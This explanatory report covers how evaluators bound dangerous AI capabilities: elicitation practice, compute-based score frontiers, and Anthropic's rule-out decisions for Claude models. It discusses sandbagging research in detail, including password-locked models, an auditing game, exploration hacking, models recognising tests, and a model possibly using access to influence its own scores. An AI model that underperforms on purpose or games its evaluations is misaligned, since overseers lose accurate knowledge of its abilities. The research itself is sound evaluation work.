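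UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to 20 times more computing power would have. If that range applied to a dangerous skill that normally appears in models trained with 10^25 operations, good elicitation might produce it in a model trained with as few as 5 × 10^23 operations.

### Separate tasks for tuning and testing

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which offers guidance from nine countries and the European Union, draws on the UK protocol. It covers automatically graded tests and leaves most issues specific to agents to other guidance. It recommends splitting the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

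1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, which evaluators use to try things out by hand and see how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, which they use to improve prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which they use only for the final result.

The percentages are a starting point, because the number of tasks matters more than the percentage. According to the guidance, using the same tasks for tuning and for final results is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

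Splitting the tasks between tuning and final testing makes the upper bound looser. With 300 tasks, only 60 to 90 would remain for the final test. If the model failed all of them, the 95% upper limit on its success rate would be between 3.3% and 4.9%, compared with 1.0% for 300 failures. But tuning on a task normally makes success on it more likely, so if the model still fails every tuning task under the best settings found, the evaluator can reasonably count those failures too.

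Reusing tasks usually makes a model look too capable, which is the safer error for an upper bound. But it can make the model look less capable than it is if evaluators fit the prompt so closely to the tuning tasks that it works worse on others. METR therefore suggests also testing a version of the prompt that is less closely fitted to those tasks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises evaluators to record every setting they tried, why they changed it and how each change affected the score. If the last few changes were still raising the score, elicitation was unfinished. A score that has stopped rising is somewhat more reassuring, though the Naptime result shows that a plateau can be misleading.

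### A boundary drawn from other models

What other developers have achieved with similar models can also indicate how far a model could improve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that developers can realistically expect from a given amount of training compute, the number of calculations used in a model's initial training. They used results for about 5,000 existing models and 2,400 that they tested themselves. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, or were tested in the same way.

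Many of these models are versions of the same base model that developers have trained further for their own purposes. Llama-3-8B alone was the base for 633 models in the main dataset. Such a group shows how much scores can vary when the initial training is the same.

If C is the training compute and z is its base-10 logarithm, the boundary is

q(z) = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + βz))).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near y₀, rises with compute and levels off at y₀ + L. The slope β cannot be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute increases.

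Zhang and colleagues fit the curve to the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed. To do this, they penalise a model above the curve by 0.98 times its distance from the curve, and a model below it by 0.02 times its distance. If the curve moves up slightly, the penalty falls by 0.98 for each model above it and rises by 0.02 for each model below it, per unit of movement. With 100 models, these effects balance when two are above the curve and 98 are below. (They use a slightly smoothed version of this penalty.)

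The researchers chose a quantile instead of the highest score partly because the highest score tends to rise as more people train models, even if methods don't improve. It is also sensitive to outliers. One model based on the small Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.48 on hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with that base scored 0.08. The higher-scoring model might have been trained on the test questions, though the researchers did not investigate this. But a model trained with a better technique would also be an outlier at first, and an upper bound on danger should account for it.

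### Checks on later models

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each period and tested it on the next. The table gives the estimated boundary at 10^24 operations and how well the curves matched the next period's models.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 operations | Fit to the next period |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.83 | some drift upwards |
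| BBH (varied reasoning) | 0.70 | stable |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 0.56 | stable |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 0.54 | clear drift upwards |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.54 | stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.42 | stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The share above it was therefore between 0% and 4%, up to twice the intended 2%.

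The boundary also held up fairly well on the 2,400 models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves, which were released between April 2024 and March 2026. It stayed above the best new scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where models with the most training compute scored above it.

An old boundary would have been a very poor upper limit for mathematics. In a related analysis, the researchers estimated how the boundary depends on a model's size and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end on hard mathematics, and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro.

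How much further training can add also varies by task. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. An evaluator who tests a base model therefore needs a much larger safety margin for mathematics or following instructions than for factual knowledge.

### Choosing which models to test

Testing thousands of models is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to choose a smaller set. They assume that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its number of parameters, and divide the range of training compute into B bins. Let v_b(S) be the expected variance of the fitted curve in the middle of bin b if the evaluator tests only the models in set S, and let n_b(S) be the number of those models in the bin. The method looks for the set that maximises

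−(1/B) · Σ v_b(S) + λ · Σ log(n_b(S) + ε)

without exceeding the budget. The first term favours models that reduce uncertainty about the curve. The second spreads the tests over different levels of compute, because adding models to a nearly empty bin increases the logarithm more than adding them to a full one. The constant λ sets the balance between the two, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm defined for empty bins.

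Finding the best set exactly would be difficult, so the method adds models one at a time, choosing the one that gives the greatest improvement relative to the testing it requires. It chooses using each model's size and training compute and a rough initial estimate of the curve, without needing the model's score. With about 20% of the full testing budget, the resulting boundaries were nearly as good as those based on all the models. For GPQA and MUSR, 5% was enough.

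These savings make the boundary easier to update as new models appear, but they do not reduce the number of tasks needed to establish what any one model can do.

### What the compute boundary leaves out

The boundary is set so that about one model in 50 exceeds it. Among 50 independent models with the same training compute, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 64%. A leading developer's new model may be much more likely to exceed it than a typical leaderboard entry, because far more skill and money go into its training. Zhang and colleagues call their estimates conservative, which is reasonable for a developer who wants to know what score they can reliably reach with a given training budget. The estimates are not conservative as an upper bound on danger, because they may be too low.

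The boundary reflects only the training methods in its data. The leaderboard tests every model with the same standard procedure, so a gain like Naptime's, from new tools and repeated attempts, would not show up in the scores. The curve is also based only on compute used in initial training, so two models at the same point on it may have had very different amounts of later training.

Checks on later periods covered only compute levels already in the earlier data, so they don't show whether the curve holds for a model trained with more compute than any before it. Zhang and colleagues did find that a sigmoid fits the GPQA scores of leading closed models with known training compute about as well as a more flexible curve.

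If someone invents a much better training method, Zhang and colleagues expect too many new models to exceed the old boundary, which would be a signal to fit a new one. Several models would already have exceeded the boundary by then.

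## Models trained to conceal a skill, as a test of elicitation

When better elicitation raises a model's score, the evaluator still doesn't know how much skill remains hidden. Naturally occurring cases rarely help, because evaluators usually learn of a missed skill only when somebody finds a way to elicit it. Some researchers therefore train a model to conceal a skill they have already measured, then apply an elicitation method and compare the score it recovers with the score they know the model can reach.

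Suppose a model scores 10% when concealing a skill and 60% when using it. An elicitation method that raises the score from 10% to 50% has recovered 80% of the gap, but an evaluator who took 50% as the model's limit would underestimate it by ten points.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

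In this experiment, a model counts as having a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the prompt then supplies the skill. The experiment therefore tests whether elicitation finds what a user could get by prompting, not how much new tools or long further training could add.

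The four main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, MMLU multiple-choice questions, and explaining the bug in a piece of code. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On most tasks, they imitated a one-billion-parameter model.

On tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, often recovered most of the hidden skill from a single good demonstration, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. On code critiques, the models never reached their known level when trained on reference critiques, but came very close when trained on critiques from the unlocked model. Even correct demonstrations can fail to recover the full skill if the model cannot imitate them well.

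Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the skill in programming and code critiques. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model being imitated was so weak that there were few correct answers to reinforce.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on password-locked models and on models trained with a different technique that made the skill harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the skill in both kinds of model. The successful prompts included worked examples and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's answer. Activation steering, which alters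 the model's internal signals while it runs, did not work.

On programming problems, prompting failed for the harder models. Only further training recovered the skill, either on demonstrations or on examples of complying with requests the model might refuse (anti-refusal training). An evaluator who checked the prompts on multiple-choice questions and then relied on them for programming would have set the upper bound on the models' capability too low.

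### A game between two teams

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were concealing something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and another team had to identify the underperforming ones. The second team could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew to be honest.

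The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks. Prompting was especially misleading because it improved some honest models more than it improved Cedar.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on one demonstration per task raised its scores so much that the team became 96% confident it was sandbagging. The team still classified only two models correctly, partly because it ran out of time and partly because the same training raised an honest model's score on graduate-level science questions by ten points.

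Such a false alarm is a problem for detecting sandbagging, but an evaluator setting an upper bound can use the higher score without knowing why it rose.

Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration also worked on Oak, a model that underperformed only on a set of computer security puzzles. The demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The password score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and a method that matches it may still miss some of the model's ability.

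### Why training might bound a model that underperforms

Redwood Research sets out when fine-tuning lets an evaluator bound a model that may be sandbagging. The evaluator trains the model on some tasks and measures it on others. The argument needs three claims:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Training penalises that underperformance.
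3. Training removes what it penalises, on the test tasks as well.

Training can miss underperformance that occurs only on the test tasks. In an example from Redwood Research, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. One task tests whether the model can collude with other models, and it has an even chance of landing in the test half. If it does, and the model underperforms only on that task, training never corrects the underperformance, and the model appears unable to collude. Swapping the halves does not help, because the model still takes the collusion test only after training on other tasks.

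The danger falls quickly as the model underperforms on more tasks. If it underperforms on two of the ten, the chance that both land in the test half is 22%. The chance is 8% for all three of three tasks, and 0.4% for all five of five.

Drawing both sets from the same distribution gives a guarantee only when there are many tasks. If a model underperforms on a share s of all tasks, the chance that n random training tasks include none of them is (1 − s)^n. For a share of 10%, that chance is 59% with five training tasks, and it takes 29 to bring it below 5%. For a share of 1%, getting below 5% takes about 300 training tasks, the same number as in the zero-success formula. Redwood Research therefore advises developers to ask directly whether a model might sandbag in training, instead of relying on a random split.

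The experiments fit this part of the argument well. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one area of mathematics recovered the skill in other areas, and that training on either programming or mathematics transferred to the other. This mostly held even when each domain had its own password, though transfer on MMLU varied by domain. But those models concealed their skill in every domain, so they would underperform on any training task. Cedar also concealed its skill broadly, and training on one task usually improved its performance on the others. Oak underperformed only on the security puzzles, and training on its other tasks did not improve its score there.

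Evaluators sometimes deliberately train and test a model on different tasks, because training on the test task can teach a skill the model did not have. In the auditing game, one demonstration of noughts and crosses raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. Counting a newly taught skill as one the model already had makes an upper bound too high. This is safer than a bound that is too low, but it could make a harmless model look dangerous.

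Training on demonstrations rewards a model for matching the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator is weaker, training does not penalise the model for concealing ability beyond the demonstrator's. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their known level, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens evaluations like the one Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

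People can partly compensate by working slowly. Someone could spend a week preparing or checking an action that an AI agent produces in five minutes, so the problem might arise only with highly superhuman models. But a model can be superhuman at one skill much earlier. For example, it might recognise the author of an anonymous account from the writing style, and a hurried tester would not demonstrate or notice that ability.

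Fine-tuning should work quickly, because "do not underperform" is a simple rule, much like "do not refuse", and a few examples are enough to stop a model refusing. The single-demonstration results support this. In a harder test, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models to conceal a skill from the start, instead of adding the concealment later. These models needed two to four times as many examples, but the skill still came back.

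Underperformance on a few tasks out of many is harder to remove, because it hardly changes the average score that training optimizes. Reinforcement learning can also miss a hidden skill, because it reinforces only what the model tries. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) trained models to underperform on biosecurity and AI research tasks, and the models' scores stayed low through reinforcement learning meant to raise them. Fine-tuning on demonstrations quickly recovered the skill. Good demonstrations are therefore more important, but reinforcement learning is the usual alternative when nobody can write them.

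### Smooth trends and expected weaknesses

A developer could avoid these difficulties by showing that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence: the model cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and its strengths and weaknesses are unsurprising. To match the last two patterns, a sandbagging model would have to fail by the right amount to stay on the trend and get easier questions right more often than harder ones.

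A sandbagging model would also be easier to spot if it underperformed on only a few tasks, because those low scores would stand out against the rest. Spreading the underperformance across many tasks would make ordinary training more likely to remove it, since developers work hard to improve general skills.

Uneven skill across domains makes the dilemma much easier to escape. METR found far shorter time horizons for computer use than for software, with no suggestion that the models were holding back. In the earlier example of five domains, a model with a typical horizon in one domain could cut it to a sixth and still be only about one standard deviation below the mean. Evaluators also know least about what to expect in domains where they have tested few models.

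Trends have a similar problem, because many abilities do not improve smoothly. UK AISI revised its cybersecurity trend upwards within three months, and two models then exceeded the faster trend. A model that concealed its progress could have stayed on the older trend and looked normal.

The auditing game shows that expectations can mislead. One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the small reference model with extra layers that only made it look larger. Because the team expected more from a model of that size, it was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging. Cedar imitated the same small model, and the team found nothing suspicious in its answers.

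### Whether artificial concealment resembles the real thing

All of these models were trained to underperform. They closely resemble a model whose developer deliberately hides its abilities from an auditor, though such a developer might also try to make the model resist fine-tuning. They are less like a model that underperforms because of its own goals, or one with a skill that has never come up in testing.

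Artificially hidden skills are probably easier to elicit than naturally hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password-locked model can follow a simple switch, whereas natural underperformance may depend on context in complicated ways. They had also just trained the strong behaviour into the model, so it may have been easier to recover than a natural hidden skill. In some cases, even training on the weak model's answers slightly raised the score, which suggests that the concealment was fragile.

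The strength of the concealment also varies between studies. In a comment on *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a researcher from the 2024 project wrote that the paper's password locks seemed much weaker than the earlier ones. The 2024 mathematics model had not improved with worked examples or simple attempts to get around its training. Prompting may therefore have worked in the 2025 study partly because its models were easy to unlock.

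Taylor and colleagues note that their models underperformed by reflex, without reasoning about it, so a real sandbagging model could be easier or harder to detect. It might have to work out when and how to fail, and evaluators could catch it by reading its reasoning. But it might also adapt to attempts at elicitation, which their models could not do.

Redwood Research argues that the way a model came to underperform should not matter much if training works for the reasons given above, and that a few varied examples would support this. The results so far are mixed:

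| Method | Greenblatt and colleagues | Hofstätter and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | not the focus | worked on multiple choice, failed on programming for the harder models | unreliable |
| Anti-refusal training | not tested | worked on programming | failed |
| Reinforcement learning | worked if the first answers were good enough | not tested | not tested |
| Demonstrations of other tasks | mostly worked | not tested | worked on Cedar, failed on Oak |
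| Good demonstrations of the same task | worked, with a gap on code critiques | worked | worked |

Only good demonstrations of the same task were consistently effective. All three studies used tasks whose answers a computer can check, so they give little evidence about open-ended research or persuasion.

### Whether current models recognise tests

A model that underperforms only on tests has to recognise them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured this ability in 12 models (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). They showed each model records of 413 test interactions and 333 real ones, and asked it up to five questions about where each record came from. They then calculated the chance that a random test record would receive a higher "test" score than a random real one, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

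The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87, and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. The real records came from public sources, mostly chats and programming sessions, so the models might do better or worse on a developer's own traffic.

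Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests without being asked. That bound depends on elicitation too, because using the same questions for every model lowered some results by up to 0.08, and a model could hide this ability by answering dishonestly.

Instead of asking models whether they are being tested, researchers can examine the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that this activity could be used to tell test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

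The evidence that models fail tests on purpose is weaker than the evidence that they recognise them. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that cues about the consequences of a test could make models underperform without any training in deception. On programming tasks, however, models wrote that they intended to do badly and then produced correct code. Jang and colleagues found that leading models can reason about holding back during training but are much less inclined to do so. Redwood Research has suggested that a model may be unable to work out how to sandbag. These findings make that suggestion less reassuring, though a model that can plan to underperform may still not do it.

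Even occasional deliberate failure would weaken an upper bound. Suppose a model deliberately fails a share f of the test tasks it could solve. If its true success rate is p, its success rate on the test is p(1 − f). After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate becomes

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − f)).

With 300 failures, the limit is 1% if the model always tries, 10% if it hides nine successes in ten, and 100%, which is no limit at all, if it hides 99 in 100. A model that fails to notice some tests will show its skill on them, which helps the evaluator. But Li and colleagues' figures can't be used as values of f, because they measure how well a model ranks records, not how often it would act on a suspicion that it was being tested.

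Nobody can estimate f from the failed tests alone. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on demonstrations of the test tasks as a precaution, without first trying to prove that a model is sandbagging. For tasks that people can demonstrate well, the experiments suggest this training would bring f close to zero. For tasks beyond the best human demonstrators, the evaluator still has to assume a value for f.

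## How Anthropic and OpenAI rule dangerous capabilities in or out

Developers have to choose safeguards for a model before anyone can say how much hidden skill it may have. Anthropic and OpenAI explain many of these choices in system cards, which they publish with new models to report tests and results. The choices depend heavily on whether the developer can make a rule-out, a decision that the model lacks a named dangerous capability. A rule-out is a yes-or-no form of upper bound, in which the developer claims that the model's ability is below a threshold.

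### The inability argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out the reasoning needed to rule out a dangerous capability. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given deployment. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds if the system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. They compare this to arguing that a diamond is safe from a robber because the robber is an infant.

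To argue that a model can't cause a particular harm, a red team first lists the ways users or the model itself could cause it. The team then designs proxy tasks that the model would have to be able to do for any of those ways to work. For example, if the feared outcome is a model that earns money and copies itself across the internet, a proxy task might be to set up an account on an online marketplace for small jobs. The developer then trains the model on demonstrations of the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails at them.

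The argument works only if every model that could cause the harm could also do the proxy task. The task must therefore be easier than causing the harm, and there must be no way to cause the harm without being able to do the task. For example, a model that cannot open the account might still find another source of income.

Passing a proxy task proves much less than failing it, since a model that can open an account may be far from surviving on its own. As models improve, they tend to pass the proxy tasks first, so the developer can no longer rule out the dangerous capability but doesn't know whether the model has it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic therefore distinguishes rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Rule-in evaluations require reliable success on harder tasks and usually involve trials with people.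 If a model passes the rule-out evaluations but fails the rule-in ones, the tests don't show whether it has crossed the threshold.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend a safety margin, which developers can measure by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model can carry out only a simplified cyberattack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that attack and a real one carried out without help.

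Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be very strong, but only for fairly weak systems. They expect a system that could automate half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous capabilities. A developer would then need a control argument, which claims that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm.

### Assumptions a developer would have to declare

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind such arguments. For a model that already exists, they list three:

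1. The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous ones.
3. The evaluators have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

As in their work on what evaluations can and cannot do, they consider such assumptions easier to defend for misuse by people than for a model acting on its own. An autonomous model might, for example, cause the harm by a route that does not require the skills the proxy tasks test.

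Developers also test current models for precursor capabilities, which should appear before dangerous ones, to judge whether the next model will be dangerous. This judgment relies on seven assumptions. Three are the ones above, applied to future threats and precursors. The fourth is that the dangerous capability cannot appear without the precursor, and the fifth is that the two are far enough apart in training compute for a test to fall between them. The last two are that the developer tracks everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms, and can turn this into accurate forecasts.

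According to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody can currently rigorously justify the assumptions about precursors and the compute gap. Even if each of the seven assumptions had a 95% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all seven were true would be only about 70%. The remaining 30% is not a probability of catastrophe, because the real assumptions are probably correlated and a model is not necessarily dangerous if one of them is false.

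Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare their assumptions and outside experts to review the justifications. They also suggest halting high-risk development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They judge that this rule would stop any developer whose safety case depends on forecasting dangerous capabilities from precursors. Declaring the assumptions would be useful even without the halt, because outsiders could see which one a developer relies on most when it rules out a capability.

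The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is less strict. Under its safety and security chapter, developers who sign it should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation in the tests, and safeguards that fail. The developer's elicitation should at least match what relevant attackers could realistically achieve. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so the developer must decide how far below a threshold is far enough.

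### Claude Opus 4 and the middle zone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had gone beyond its baseline of ASL-2. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether the model needed these protections. The policy requires the higher standard unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

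A model met the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested mainly for biological risks. The table shows four of the tests.

| Test | Ruled out if | Of concern if | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial with people | uplift of 2.8× or less | uplift of 5× or more | 2.53× |
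| Long virology task 1, five attempts | below 50% | above 80% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2, five attempts | below 50% | above 80% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | below 27 of 33 | 27 of 33 or more | 17 of 33 |

The results were mixed. The model scored well below the threshold on the knowledge questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. It scored above the higher threshold on the first virology task. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model over three days reported that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

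In the weapons-planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and the group that could also use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. Uplift is the ratio of the two scores.

The measured uplift of 2.53 was below the rule-out line of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to the line to rule the capability out. A rough calculation supports that decision, because the 95% interval for the uplift extends well above 2.8. Each score came with an error of plus or minus 13 points. The interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 if that error is the spread between individual participants, or from about 1.4 to 4.4 if it is a 95% margin on the average.

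This trial could not have shown an uplift of 5×, the higher line. The control score was 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×. A result below 5× therefore can't be used to tell whether the model had crossed that line. Anthropic also gave an alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, the trial could not have shown that either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

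The trial is an indirect measure because the participants only wrote plans. Anthropic acknowledged that real attacks also require hands-on skill, materials and persistence, but kept a similar threshold to be cautious.

The decision on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, relied heavily on judgement. The model scored 55% and 64% on the two virology tasks, both above the rule-out line, and its uplift was 1.70×. Anthropic still ruled out ASL-3 capabilities because the results as a whole, including those from the specialists, looked less worrying.

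### Ruling out the next level for Opus 4

Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 weapons threshold, which concerned substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources. The evidence was thinner than that confidence suggests. One specialist spent two days discussing weapons design with versions of the model. The models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tests, but many of their answers on the other two scored above the lower of two thresholds. Anthropic attributed some of the high scores to answers the models had found in the literature or remembered from training.

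On a set of unusual biology questions, the model scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when only the best of its 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. That is a sound reason for this test, although an attacker with a laboratory could check some answers.

For AI research, the ASL-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. On a set of research tasks with a rule-out threshold of 0.6, Opus 4 scored 0.355, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that the newer model scored lower partly because the prompts were tuned for the older one. If so, the score understated Opus 4's ability, and better elicitation would have brought it closer to the threshold.

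Anthropic also asked four staff members, who had each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work, whether it could replace a junior researcher. All four said no. To rule the capability out, Anthropic required that fewer than half of participants say yes and that their median estimate of the productivity gain be below threefold. With no yes answers among four people, the 95% upper limit on the share of such staff who would say yes is 53%, so the survey was too small to show with 95% confidence that the share is below half.

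### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer use benchmark results to rule out dangerous AI research capabilities, because Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds the company had set in advance. Anthropic had tested several versions of the model saved during training, including some not trained to refuse requests, and counted the best score any version achieved. This is a cautious way to set an upper bound because different versions were strongest in different domains.

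Anthropic then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees to rule the capability out. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role, given current or near-future elicitation and scaffolding. Some thought it might already be close to doing so with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. In one automated test, the model had scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one.

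According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer available on this survey's key question was that the model was unlikely (a chance below 50%) to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at zero.

Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, so METR considered it inaccurate to say that no participant believed the model met the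 threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct this.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Even if a well-designed survey of 16 people got no yes answers, the 95% upper limit on the share of all staff who would answer yes would be 17%. That limit applies only to staff opinion, and staff may be wrong about the model.

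METR also questioned the threshold itself, because a model could create the risk Anthropic is worried about without fully replacing a researcher. If AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still accelerate dramatically. Anthropic also treats AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that a model that cannot automate AI research cannot automate weapons research either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, Anthropic had declared its assumption that the proxy was valid without justifying it.

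METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied partly on its own evaluations, although the upper limit of its time-horizon estimate for the model was about 60 hours. It also relied on months of public use with no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use can show that a release decision was right, but the developer only has it after release.

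### Other thresholds for Opus 4.6

Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4.6 was below its higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, but said this was "less clear" than it would like. The model did better than Opus 4.5 on a range of biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful and led to slightly more critical errors. Anthropic's main doubt was about the threat model, and more test questions would not reduce that doubt. Partly because the relevant information is restricted, the company had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be, which capabilities they would need and how test results relate to real risk.

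The model had also saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. It solved nearly 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, within 30 attempts each, and in internal testing it showed skills the company had expected only later. The Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold at the time, so Anthropic did not have to decide whether the model had crossed one. Anthropic's more recent card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports several other cyber evaluations, with Mythos 5.1 scoring substantially higher than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. Those tests can still show that one model is stronger than another, but ruling out a dangerous capability also requires a score below which an attack would be infeasible.

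Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software for its own evaluation and to analyse results under time pressure. A misaligned model could use that access to influence its scores. Anthropic considered the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals.

Because Anthropic was so unsure of its conclusion that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold, it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, intended to meet the requirements that would apply if the model had crossed it. Anthropic had committed to writing such a report for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. As with the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, the company accepted extra obligations so that less would depend on a conclusion it could not firmly support.

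### One weapons threshold reached, the next ruled out

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. The company now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for significant help with making known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

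In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and released it with the chemical and biological protections it had used for Opus 5.

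Anthropic no longer needs an upper bound on capability for CB-1, because it applies the safeguards anyway. It still needs one to rule out CB-2, and the evidence comes largely from a small number of specialists. For Mythos 5.1, fewer than ten experts may have taken part, three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Reviewers in one outside review agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but questioned how well an automated test of RNA design elicited its abilities. The model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, while the human participants could spend two to three hours on the task. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its chemical and biological assessment, although it had done so for other risks.

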